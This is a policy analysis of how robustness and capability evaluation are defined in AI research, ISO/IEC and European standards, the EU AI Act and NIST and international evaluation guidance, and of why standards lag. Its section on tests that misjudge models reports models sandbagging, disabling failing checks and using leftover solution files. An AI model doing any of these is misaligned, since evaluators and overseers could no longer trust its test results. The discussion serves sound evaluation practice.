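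Other passages in the draft use the term more broadly. One method treats low entropy, meaning that a model concentrates its probability on a few answers, as a sign of robustness. But adversarial examples often make a classifier confidently wrong, so its entropy can be low when it has failed. The draft also presents cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of a dataset and tests it on the rest, as evidence of robustness. Many researchers would call this a test of ordinary generalisation, and the draft states that it gives only a rough estimate.

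The draft also allows robustness to be achieved through organisational measures. For example, a vision system that fails in fog could detect the fog and hand control to a person. The formula would count every foggy image as an error unless the researcher had defined a separate loss for handing over, whereas assessors using the draft can focus on how reliably the system detects fog. This partly shifts attention from result to process, but the shift is sensible because the people affected care more about the outcome than about whether the system or a person produced it.

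### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but the Act does not define robustness. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, and explicitly mentions inputs designed to cause a mistake.

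Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act separates causes by whether they are intentional. Robustness in paragraph 4 covers unintentional causes and roughly matches what researchers call non-adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness falls under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. The law therefore splits a subject that researchers usually treat together, and JTC 21 has followed this split by putting adversarial examples in its cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282.

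The line between robustness and cybersecurity is awkward in practice. A car might misread a road sign because of a patch of mud or because a vandal painted the same shape on it. The pixels and the error are identical, but the first failure is a matter of robustness and the second is a matter of cybersecurity. An engineer who trains the network to ignore such marks addresses both, but may have to document the work under two standards, each with its own criteria.

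Nolte and colleagues also see a conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which covers both accidental and deliberate threats. A high-risk system certified under that law can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, which suggests that the older, wider meaning of cybersecurity applies. Yet the AI Act assigns accidents to robustness, a split that Nolte and colleagues call artificial.

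*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness under Article 15 more broadly than Nolte and colleagues do, as a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to bypass its safeguards. Nolte and colleagues' reading fits the structure of the article better, because designed inputs appear only in paragraph 5. But the broader reading covers a case that both paragraphs may miss. A customer who is entitled to use a chatbot and tricks it into breaking its rules acts on purpose, so paragraph 4 fits poorly, and she may not be an "unauthorised third party" under paragraph 5. AESIA's guide falls between the two readings, treating cybersecurity separately but stating that protection against adversarial attacks contributes to robustness.

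The Act also lets providers achieve robustness with backup or fail-safe plans (paragraph 4), an idea found in neither the formula nor ISO/IEC 22989. Recital 75 mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation. Under the Act, a medical device that switches itself off when its readings make no sense may therefore have behaved robustly, even though it has stopped performing.

The article gives no number for "appropriate" or "as resilient as possible". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the article into a checklist for recruitment software, asks the provider to state the numerical threshold for the appropriate level of robustness, because neither the Act nor a harmonised standard supplies one.

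JTC 21 is writing the European standard on robustness, but its text is not yet public. The work began as half of a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. According to the scope reproduced in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, that draft was to provide "high-level horizontal requirements" (requirements that apply across all sectors) and a method for adapting them to particular domains or applications. JTC 21 has since given robustness its own part, which DIN lists as Part 5, a project begun in August 2026. Part 4 now covers accuracy and, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is not specific to any sector. Companies could be confused by the numbering, because AESIA's guide names prEN 18229-2 as the foundational standard for robustness, while StandICT.eu now describes the draft with that number as one on transparency.

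### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examines whether requirements that apply to every sector can give useful guidance on robustness. It argues that any claim of robustness has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable (robustness *of what*) and which changes it should withstand (robustness *to what*). The paper builds on Freiesleben and Grote's account of robustness as a relation between a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. The research formula includes a target (the loss), a modifier (the set Δ) and a domain (the population behind the average), but no tolerance. ISO/IEC 22989 names only the target, which is performance.

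The choice of performance measure matters because systems make different kinds of error. A filter that selects videos for children should block every harmful video, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop looking for thieves may prefer false alarms to missed thefts. If a disturbance doubles the number of false alarms but leaves the missed thefts unchanged, the shop might call its system robust, but a customer wrongly flagged as a thief would disagree.

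Tamponi and colleagues write that the relevant changes and tests depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model. They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, researchers attacked a classifier of kidney cancer slides with six methods, at three strengths each. In the second, researchers trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on other X-rays from the same hospital and on American ones. Both teams compared how well the system separated sick from healthy patients before and after the change, but the changes had almost nothing in common.

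The comparison shows that "robustness" can refer to very different tests in related applications, but it is weaker evidence that each application needs a different test. The kidney researchers trained on one collection of slides and tested on another from Aachen, so their classifier also faced a shift between hospitals. Someone could also attack an X-ray system as well as one that reads slides. The two teams may have run different tests because they chose different questions, not because their systems face different risks. A standard could reasonably require both kinds of test for both systems, which would support horizontal requirements.

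Under their proposal, horizontal standards would keep the shared principles and terms. Standards for particular domains, such as healthcare, would list the disturbances that matter there, trace their causes and point to suitable tests for each stage of development. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of recommended methods, benchmarks and sandboxes (supervised test environments that the Act provides for). Companies could propose additions, but new methods would remain informative until the organisations formally updated their recommendations.

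The Commission's standardisation request partly supports this. It allows specifications for particular domains and, according to Tamponi and colleagues, calls for standards to offer at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing between them. But a report from the Commission's research centre favours a small number of horizontal requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues think it is hardly feasible to achieve both.

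The repository is the weaker part of their proposal. Companies would have a reason to submit tests that their own products pass, and nobody would have to use the harder ones because the new entries would be informative rather than mandatory. The lists of disturbances look more useful because they would address the main gap in the international draft, which requires a company to justify its choice of disturbances but gives an auditor little to compare it with. Tamponi and colleagues wrote before that draft was available and doubted that Part 3 could cover every context. Part 3 does supply a procedure for setting thresholds, but it applies only to neural networks and leaves the choice of disturbances to the organisation.

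### One classifier under each text

Suppose a company makes a neural network that looks for tumours in medical scans. It correctly labels 95% of clean scans, 90% of blurred scans and 40% of scans altered by the worst perturbations that testers could find within a stated limit. The company has documented that accuracy may drop by five percentage points under blur, and has set no other threshold.

| Text | Blur (95% to 90%) | Worst-case perturbation (95% to 40%) |
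|---|---|---|
| Research measures | Average loss of 10% for this kind of blur | Worst-case loss of at least 60% for this Δ |
| ISO/IEC 22989, read literally | Not robust, because performance fell | Not robust |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | A degree of robustness, with no pass mark | A much lower degree, with no pass mark |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Ways to measure the drop, with no verdict | The same |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2022 draft) | A measurement, but not a proof | A counterexample for every scan whose label the testers managed to change |
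| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Not robust to blur if the threshold is exactly five points | No threshold, so no verdict |
| AI Act, Article 15 | A question of robustness under paragraph 4 | A question of cybersecurity under paragraph 5 |

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 requires the drop in performance to be "lower than" the threshold, so, read literally, a five-point drop under blur fails a five-point threshold. The company could reply that it documented five points as a *permitted* drop, which would put its threshold just above five. Both readings require more precision than the measurement has, because with 1,000 test scans, chance alone could move the blurred score by about two points either way. The rule on performance drops does not mention a margin of error.

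Under the draft, the drop of 55 points counts as neither a pass nor a fail, because the company never named the perturbation as one its system should withstand. An auditor would have some grounds to object, since the draft requires organisations to identify, document and evaluate risks to robustness, and it counts adversarial robustness as part of in-domain robustness. But she would have to argue that the company overlooked a risk, because she could not point to a failed test. A company with the same classifier that had set an adversarial threshold of 20 points and missed it would look worse on paper than this one.

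It is harder for a company to satisfy the Act with a document it wrote itself. If an easy change in training would halve the effect of blur, a five-point drop is arguably not "as resilient as possible", even if the company's own threshold allows it. Meeting the blur threshold also doesn't satisfy paragraph 5, which requires the company to address the worst-case result as a cybersecurity issue.

None of the texts specifies which errors make up the five-point drop in accuracy. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 scans show a tumour, and that the classifier's 50 errors on the unblurred scans are all false alarms. On the blurred scans it makes 100 errors, and the additional 50 could come from missing all 50 tumours. Accuracy would still have fallen only by the amount the company allowed.

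## What capability evaluation means in research and in standards

Capability evaluation, as safety researchers use the term, measures the most that anyone can get a model to do, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst result an attacker can get out of it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into a power company's network. Asking the model once isn't enough to find out, because the criminal might try hundreds of prompts, connect the model to hacking tools or train it further on examples of break-ins. Researchers therefore try these things too, a process they call elicitation, and the developer judges the danger by the best performance they get.

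Researchers rarely write this as a formula, but it has the same shape as the one for robustness:

> C = max P(success | e), taking the maximum over all e in E

- *C* is the model's capability at a task, such as exploiting a flaw in a web server.
- *e* is one way of running the model: a prompt, a set of tools, a number of attempts, perhaps some extra training.
- *P(success | e)* is the chance that the model completes the task when someone runs it that way.
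- *E* is the set of ways open to the people the developer is worried about.

*E* plays the same role here as Δ, the set of permitted changes, plays in robustness, and it causes the same difficulty. Nobody can try everything in *E*, so a test shows only how well the best method so far has worked, and the true maximum may be higher. The maximum also depends on who the developer assumes is using the model, since a foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy can retrain it and a teenager with a free account can't.

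### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model may be able to write a convincing blackmail letter but almost never write one. How often it would write one is its propensity. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. This guidance describes propensity evaluations as measuring how likely a model or system is to behave in certain ways. If a tester asks for the letter and the model refuses, the tester has learned something about its propensity but very little about its capability.

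Capability usually matters more for misuse, because a criminal supplies the intention and will look for a way around the model's refusals. Propensity matters more when a model acts with little supervision. If a company lets a model run its email, it wants to know whether the model would ever threaten a customer, something the model can do without elicitation.

A benchmark score is evidence about capability, but two laboratories can get different scores for the same model on the same questions if one lets the model reason for longer.

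Product quality tests check whether a system does what its users need. ISO/IEC 25059 lists quality characteristics of this kind, and NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft on assessing AI applications, describes testing as a source of evidence that systems can "effectively meet individual or organizational goals" while limiting harm. A chatbot that handles refunds perfectly would do well in such a test. The model inside it might also be able to write malware, but testing how it handles refunds would not reveal that.

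The two kinds of test also often have different targets. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that much evaluation research has looked at models, although people mostly use AI through applications built on them. This leaves a gap in testing product quality, but there is good reason to test the bare model for dangerous capabilities, since a determined user may get round any safeguards the application's maker has added.

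### Why elicitation is part of the meaning

Suppose a model exploits a certain flaw in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 50 all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so at least one succeeds in about 92% of runs of 50. A tester who tries once will most likely report that the model can't exploit the flaw, while one who tries 50 times will most likely report that it can. Both ran the test correctly, but they measured different things, and only the second result is much use to someone defending the web server.

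Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts "pass@k". The network warns evaluators that the choice between pass@k, a majority vote and a plain average affects what they are measuring. The size of the effect is easy to work out for five independent attempts at two tasks, one that the model solves 5% of the time and one that it solves 60% of the time:

| Scoring rule | Task solved in 5% of attempts | Task solved in 60% of attempts |
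|---|---|---|
| Average over attempts | 5% | 60% |
| At least one success in five | 23% | 99% |
| At least three successes in five | 0.1% | 68% |
| Five successes in five | Almost 0% | 8% |

The second row matters most when the concern is a burglar, who needs only one success, while a hospital that relies on the model every day would care more about the last row.

The calculation for 50 attempts holds for a single task but can mislead when applied to an average. Suppose a model scores 5% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. If it has a 5% chance of solving each task, it will solve about 92 of them given 50 attempts at each. If it always solves the same five tasks and never the others, it will still solve only five. The published score would be the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each task over several attempts to tell them apart.

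Repeated attempts help an attacker only if he can tell which one worked. This is easy in hacking, where a login attempt either succeeds or fails. It is much harder with instructions for making a toxin. If 49 of 50 recipes are wrong, finding the one that works takes dangerous laboratory testing. Reporting pass@50 for both would therefore overstate the danger from toxin instructions relative to the danger from hacking.

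Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) shows the effect of more elicitation. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, under Anthropic's ordinary settings. Anthropic then ran several attempts at each problem in parallel, discarded those that broke the software's existing tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. The score rose to 80.2%, nearly 40 more problems, with no change to the model. This is a stricter test than pass@k because the procedure had to select one answer without access to the correct one. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, found a similar effect in hacking tasks, where bigger budgets for each test led to higher success rates.

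### When a test gets a model wrong

A model can do worse in a test than it could elsewhere for mundane reasons. It may refuse the task or misread the format of the question, or its host may be running a compressed version. More worryingly, the model may recognise the test and behave differently, perhaps by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The network tells evaluators to report any sign in the model's written reasoning that it suspects a test, but adds that the absence of such signs doesn't rule this out. More prompting may not reveal the full ability of a model that is holding back.

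Evaluations can also overstate what a model can do. Models have found answers online, switched off the checks they were failing and used solution files left in the test environment. A model may also have seen the questions during training. NIST has tried to prevent this by keeping test data secret in a programme that starts with models that read images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

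Researchers often call a test score a lower bound on capability, reasoning that a model that has done something once can do it. This is sound for a single task that the model actually solved, but not if the model cheated.

Elicitation can itself produce a false result. If a tester tries 30 prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to divide the questions into three sets that do not overlap. The tester experiments with two to five questions, tunes the prompts and settings on 70–80%, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

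The remedy makes the final score less precise because fewer questions count toward it. With 200 questions, the tester might explore with 4, tune on 150 and keep 46 for the final score. If the model gets half right, chance alone could move a score on 46 questions by about 14 points either way, compared with 7 points on all 200. The network says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

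### NIST's draft on benchmarks

On 30 January 2026 NIST released a first draft of NIST AI 800-2, voluntary government guidance on testing language models with automated benchmarks, and took comments until 31 March. As of early December 2026, NIST's recent AI announcements included no final version. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Its main readers are technical staff at companies that build, use or test AI.

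The draft is mostly about capability, but NIST uses the term "performance optimization" for what researchers call capability elicitation. The tester does much the same work in both cases, changing prompts and settings until the model does better. But "elicitation" suggests that the model has an ability that hasn't appeared yet and that someone else might find later, while "performance optimization" could describe a shop improving its customer service chatbot. A tester who thinks of the job as optimization can stop when performance is good enough, but there is no such natural stopping point when testing for a dangerous ability.

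The draft still allows the researchers' meaning as one option. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from researchers at Princeton University, quotes the draft's passage on objectives: "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". The draft classes this as an emerging practice. Someone testing for dangerous abilities can therefore look for either the maximum or the average and still follow the draft.

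The Princeton letter objects instead that benchmarks measure accuracy almost exclusively and neglect reliability, meaning whether a model behaves the same way each time, handles reworded prompts, can predict when it is likely to fail and avoids disastrous mistakes. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability had improved only a little. They describe the findings as preliminary, and the models are now old. They propose that NIST make repeated runs a basic part of the method, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

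This argument is a good one for products, since a customer should want to know whether an agent that succeeds 70% of the time fails on the same tasks every time. It is weaker for judging danger. A model that breaks into a network on one attempt in twenty is very unreliable, but a criminal who can keep trying could still use it. Repeated runs would serve both purposes if the report includes the result of each run and not just a verdict on consistency.

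The letter also shows that the glossary in NIST's draft defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", which avoids the problem with "any circumstances" in ISO/IEC 22989. NIST adapted the definition from an ISO/IEC vocabulary of trustworthiness.

NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. One of the benchmarks it uses, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 difficult science questions. If a model gets 80% of them right, that score is its accuracy on those questions, apart from some randomness in its answers. As an estimate of its accuracy on all questions of that kind, the score could easily be off by five or six points. Capability claims are nearly always about the wider population, because people worry about what a model can do beyond the particular questions it was tested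 on.

### The international network's guidance

The network that wrote the July 2026 guidance has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sharper focus on measurement. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as the network's first completed best-practice document. This government guidance is for outside evaluators, who test models for businesses and governments, and it builds on NIST's draft.

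The guidance takes the term "capability elicitation" from research but defines it more loosely. It means "unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities" after training, to measure them at a level relevant to the purpose of the test. A glossary entry adds that this "does not always mean trying to assess the upper-bound". The guidance also defines capability evaluation broadly, as any test of how a model performs on certain tasks.

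This is broadening, in the sense used earlier. An evaluator who tunes a prompt until a model summarises invoices about as well as it will in an accounts office has carried out capability elicitation. Evaluators have a practical reason to stop there, since many of their clients are deciding whether to buy, and a score that took 50 attempts and a specialist to reach would mislead them. The danger is that later readers may misunderstand what was done, because "We conducted capability elicitation" could now describe either a month of trying to get a model to build a cyberweapon or a morning of tuning prompts to summarise invoices.

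Some of the older meaning remains in the guidance, which mentions assessing the risk of cyber misuse as a possible objective. According to the guidance, evaluators who want the upper bound may need to change prompts repeatedly to reduce refusals. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on or off, explain why, and describe any attempt to get past them.

This last instruction is a little odd, because the guidance excludes red teaming from its scope. An evaluator who tricks a model into answering a question about malware is apparently eliciting a capability if she wants to know what the model knows, and red teaming if she wants to know whether the safeguards hold, though she may type the same words in both cases. Participants at CSET's workshop also had trouble separating the two. The guidance distinguishes them by purpose, which at least requires evaluators to write their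 purpose down.

The rest of the scope excludes much of what safety researchers do when they evaluate dangerous abilities: tests of propensity, tests of agents that carry out long tasks with tools, assessments that need a specialist's judgment, and studies of uplift, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. The network refers readers to other work for several of these, and UK AISI expects the next guidance to emphasize agents.

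Interpreting the results is also out of scope, although dangerous capabilities were originally measured to decide whether a model was safe to release, and that decision depends on interpretation. An evaluator who follows the guidance carefully can produce a well-documented score, such as 40% on a set of hacking tasks, but someone else has to decide whether that score is alarming.

The guidance on comparability is better than a simple rule would have been. Evaluators should always score answers the same way, but they can vary the prompts. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, and a low score then shows only that the prompt was bad. Auditors tend to prefer a fixed procedure, but evaluators may need a different prompt for each model to find out what it can do.

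### The EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, stays closest to the research meaning. Independent experts drafted it to help developers meet the AI Act's duties for these models, and signing is voluntary. Of the three kinds of text, it most resembles government guidance. It is neither a law nor a consensus standard, although the Act gives it a legal role that ordinary guidance lacks.

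The safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. The chapter's third appendix, as the network notes, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test of hacking ability has internal validity if a high score reflects skill at hacking and not, for instance, the model's finding a solution file left in a folder. It has external validity if success in the test predicts success on real networks, and it is reproducible if another team repeating it gets about the same result.

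The appendix also commits signatories to elicitation that is at least state of the art, with methods that reduce the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers. They must put in at least as much effort as the people likely to misuse the model could. This comes close to specifying *E*. For example, a signatory worried about organised criminals can't stop after one prompt, since such criminals would keep trying. The Code also treats a model's capabilities and its propensities as separate sources of risk, so a developer can't use evidence about one to answer a question about the other.

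The Code doesn't specify a number of attempts or a budget. Its "state of the art" standard rises as researchers find better methods, whereas a fixed rule of, say, 50 attempts would soon look inadequate. But people could disagree about what the state of the art was on the day of the test, especially when the best methods are inside the companies that have to meet the requirement. An outsider would find it hard to show that a developer had tested less thoroughly than it could have.

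### Governments wrote it down first

None of these texts is a consensus standard. SC 42's nearest project seems to be ISO/IEC 42119-8, which is still a working draft and treats testing as a matter of system quality. The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, so the European drafts on robustness and cybersecurity were not meant for determining a model's most dangerous capabilities.

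Capability evaluation has reached official texts through the agencies that carry it out. NIST attributes its draft partly to its experience evaluating frontier models with leading American companies. UK AISI runs such tests too. A national standards body usually has no access to an unreleased model and may have nobody on its mirror committee who has tried to elicit a dangerous ability from one. Unlike standards bodies, the agencies could also publish without a ballot.

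The wording therefore comes from a small group. NIST (2026) called the result of the network's San Diego discussions a "preliminary consensus" and said it reflected many of NIST's own efforts. This is consensus in the everyday sense, not the ISO/IEC sense. NIST invited anyone to comment on its draft but does not plan to publish the comments. A researcher who dislikes the phrase "performance optimization" can write to NIST, as the Princeton group did about reliability, but has no right to a reply, unlike a national body that comments on a committee draft.

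The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it had not disclosed the document or the measures that testers would use, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Companies could therefore be agreeing to capability evaluations under a definition that outsiders cannot check.

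The agencies' wording may still reach the committees. NIST has been preparing a "zero draft" on AI testing, which it writes itself and then offers to standards bodies as a starting point. In 2025 it asked for comments on an outline intended to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. If SC 42 takes up the draft, its members could object to definitions that the agencies have already been using for a year or more, but they may find it easier to keep those definitions.

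### A lower bound that people read as a ceiling

Official texts have concentrated on benchmarks for good reasons. A benchmark is cheap to run, and another team can repeat it or apply it to a rival's model. NIST suggests that benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. A red team's report or an expert's opinion is much harder to check. Anyone comparing the hacking ability of this year's models with last year's will probably need some kind of benchmark.

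Benchmarks also favour abilities that a computer can mark. The network warns that automating scoring can push evaluators towards whatever is easy to score. In hacking tests, the designer can hide a password in the target system and check whether the model found it. But marking advice on growing a pathogen requires someone who knows the subject, and graders may disagree. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models when nearly all of them score close to 100%, and they can't measure how much more those models can do.

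NIST has begun work on one way to fill the gap. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced NIST's draft on uplift, which was published on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order directed US agencies to use for AI.) If 20 of 100 people complete a task with an internet search and 30 of another 100 complete it with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. This measure is closer to what a developer needs to know about misuse than any score the model earns alone. However, measuring uplift is slow and expensive, and the result depends on who takes part, because novices may gain a lot from a model that teaches an expert nothing.

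The most common misreading of a benchmark is to treat a model's score on one test as the most it can do. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve half of a set of 100 hacking tasks. It tests a new model with its usual prompt and one attempt at each task, and the model solves 35. The developer reports that the model is below the threshold. The report is accurate if the threshold refers to that exact test. But if the threshold refers to what the model can do, the developer has shown only that the model can solve at least 35 tasks. With more attempts or a different prompt, it might solve 40 or 80.

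More attempts would help to narrow this down, and so would reporting the score at several attempt counts. If the model solves 35 tasks with one attempt each, 36 with ten and 36 with fifty, more attempts probably won't raise the score much, although better tools might. If it solves 35, 52 and 61, the score is still rising when the test ends, so 61 isn't evidence of a limit. NIST's draft and the network's guidance both encourage evaluators to document settings such as the number of attempts. Publishing all three scores would take little extra work, since a tester who has made fifty attempts already has the results of the first one and the first ten.

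## Why standards lag behind the research they draw on

No consensus standard covers capability evaluation yet, and no European one is in preparation. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament's researchers keep up to date. Work on standards for red teaming and robustness is further along. The table gives the main dates as of early December 2026.

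| Standard | Early research | Start of formal work | Draft sent to national bodies | Publication | Citation in the EU's Official Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red teaming | February 2022 | April 2025 | None public | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series, robustness of neural networks | December 2013 | 2018 at the earliest | Part 3: December 2025 | Part 1: 2021; Part 2: 2023 | None |
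| EN 18229-5 (planned), robustness | December 2013 | May 2023 (EU request); separate project from August 2026 | None | None | None |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | December 2013 | May 2023 (EU request) | May 2026 | Not before January 2027 | None |
| prEN 18228, risk management | No single origin | May 2023 (EU request) | May 2026 | None | None |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | No single origin | May 2023 (EU request) | May 2026 | Forecast for May 2027 | None |
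| EN 18286, quality management | No single origin | May 2023 (EU request) | Autumn 2025 | By July 2026 | October 2026 |

Perez and colleagues released their paper on automated red teaming in February 2022. SC 42 registered its project 38 months later and, nearly five years after the paper, has still not published its specification. The delay before registration depends heavily on the starting date. It was only 20 months from the DEF CON event of August 2023, which made AI red teaming widely known, but about forty years from the security teams of the 1980s. The 2022 papers are the most reasonable starting point for the AI sense of the term, because before then a committee would have had little published practice to draw on.

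For robustness, the lag can be counted from December 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, showed that tiny changes to a picture could make a network misclassify it. ISO/IEC published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* about seven years later, in 2021. The committee, SC 42, first met in April 2018, so it took about three of those years. It produced only a technical report, which cannot set requirements. The draft with a clause on measuring adversarial robustness reached national bodies in December 2025, twelve years after the research.

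Standards bodies wrote the European standards in response to a Commission request rather than a research discovery, so the lag is better measured from May 2023, when the Commission made the request. It allowed 23 months, and the first citation came after 41.

### The European delays

The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the AI Act's final text appeared, so JTC 21 began writing for a law still under negotiation. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. In June the Commission extended the deadline to August, and they missed that too. By then none of the requested drafts had gone to enquiry.

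The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the technical boards overseeing European standards work intervened twice that autumn. On 30 September, they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested drafts had been through enquiry. In mid-October, they adopted a package meant to make the standards available by the end of 2026.

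Under this package, a draft that wins its enquiry vote can be published without the formal vote, a second ballot of the national bodies. CEN and CENELEC explain that the committee then leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version. The boards also asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would see only "for information and final comments". CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. Some of JTC 21's experts objected, and the chair wrote an implementation plan to take account of their concerns.

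The accelerated timetable slipped as well. In December 2025, ETUC expected a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to go to enquiry on 23 January 2026 and one on accuracy and robustness on 11 February. A shorter draft covering only logging went out on 28 May. The catalogue entry for that draft, prEN 18229-1, gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for enquiry, so it went out more than 15 months late. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity also went to enquiry in May. Finland consulted on the risk draft, CEN's *prEN 18228* (2026), from 10 May to 9 July. Germany consulted from 11 September to 11 November on DIN's version, *AI Risk Management* (2026), which includes a German translation.

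Robustness dropped out of this timetable. In late January 2026 the working group held its last two meetings on objections to the accuracy and robustness draft, and ETUC reported in February that the text was about to go to the Commission. In July, Portail Qualité listed only three parts of the series, on logging, transparency and human oversight. A separate robustness project, Part 5, began on 4 August. DIN has no draft of it yet and still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness". The committee does not seem to have explained the move. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that the Commission's review prompted it, and the experts may have kept their text for the new project.

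### The Digital Omnibus

The Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie them to the availability of standards and other support, so that companies would have something to follow before the duties began. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, sets these:

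- 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and education, a delay of 16 months;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, a delay of a year.

The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was six days before the old deadline.

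A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The delay therefore also increases the number of systems that may never have to meet the standards. For AI in machinery, the Commission will instead write matching requirements into the machinery law.

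The Omnibus attributes the postponement to late standards and to countries that were late in setting up their national authorities. It directs the Commission to have support in place "in due time", but the new dates do not depend on that support. If JTC 21 publishes its logging standard in May 2027 as forecast, about six months will remain for the Commission to cite it and for companies to apply it. The robustness standard has no forecast publication date. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Her main objection is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which no postponement can fix. The extra time does, however, help JTC 21, which has not finished writing the standards.

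### Where the time goes

Voting accounts for less of the delay than the number of stages suggests. For a full ISO/IEC standard, the minimum voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, including a final vote, in a project that may last three years. For a technical specification, they can take as few as 20 weeks. Administrative work adds further delay. ISO registered SC 42's logging draft on 17 September 2025, but the vote could not open until 18 November because the draft had to be translated first. SC 42's standard on transparency was ready for publication that autumn but then faced what ETUC called "important administrative delays".

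Much of the remaining time goes on drafting, which depends on people the committee does not pay. At JTC 21's meeting in November 2025, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The committee had 195 eligible participants when it surveyed them in spring 2025, and 35 standards in development by July 2026. That is fewer than six people per project if each works on only one, and some also follow SC 42. Calls for contributions to the draft on datasets were still going out at the end of 2025. The September pause on new projects directly addresses this shortage. The small drafting group draws on the same experts, so it does not directly address the shortage, but it reduces the number of people who have to agree on a sentence before it goes into a draft.

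The Commission has reason to stress expertise, because its own legal checks also take time. It now assesses every draft standard it has requested before enquiry, to see whether it could support a presumption of conformity. When officials reviewed the cybersecurity draft in late 2025, they asked for so many improvements that the drafters comprehensively rewrote it. The draft reached enquiry about six months after the review. An early check may still save time overall, because a standard that fails after publication would have to go back through the committee.

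Disagreement is harder to measure. Experts filed more than 400 requests for reconsideration on the risk management draft, each asking the group to look again at how it had handled a comment. The disputed clauses included the definitions, but the total does not distinguish disagreements over what "risk" means from corrections to punctuation.

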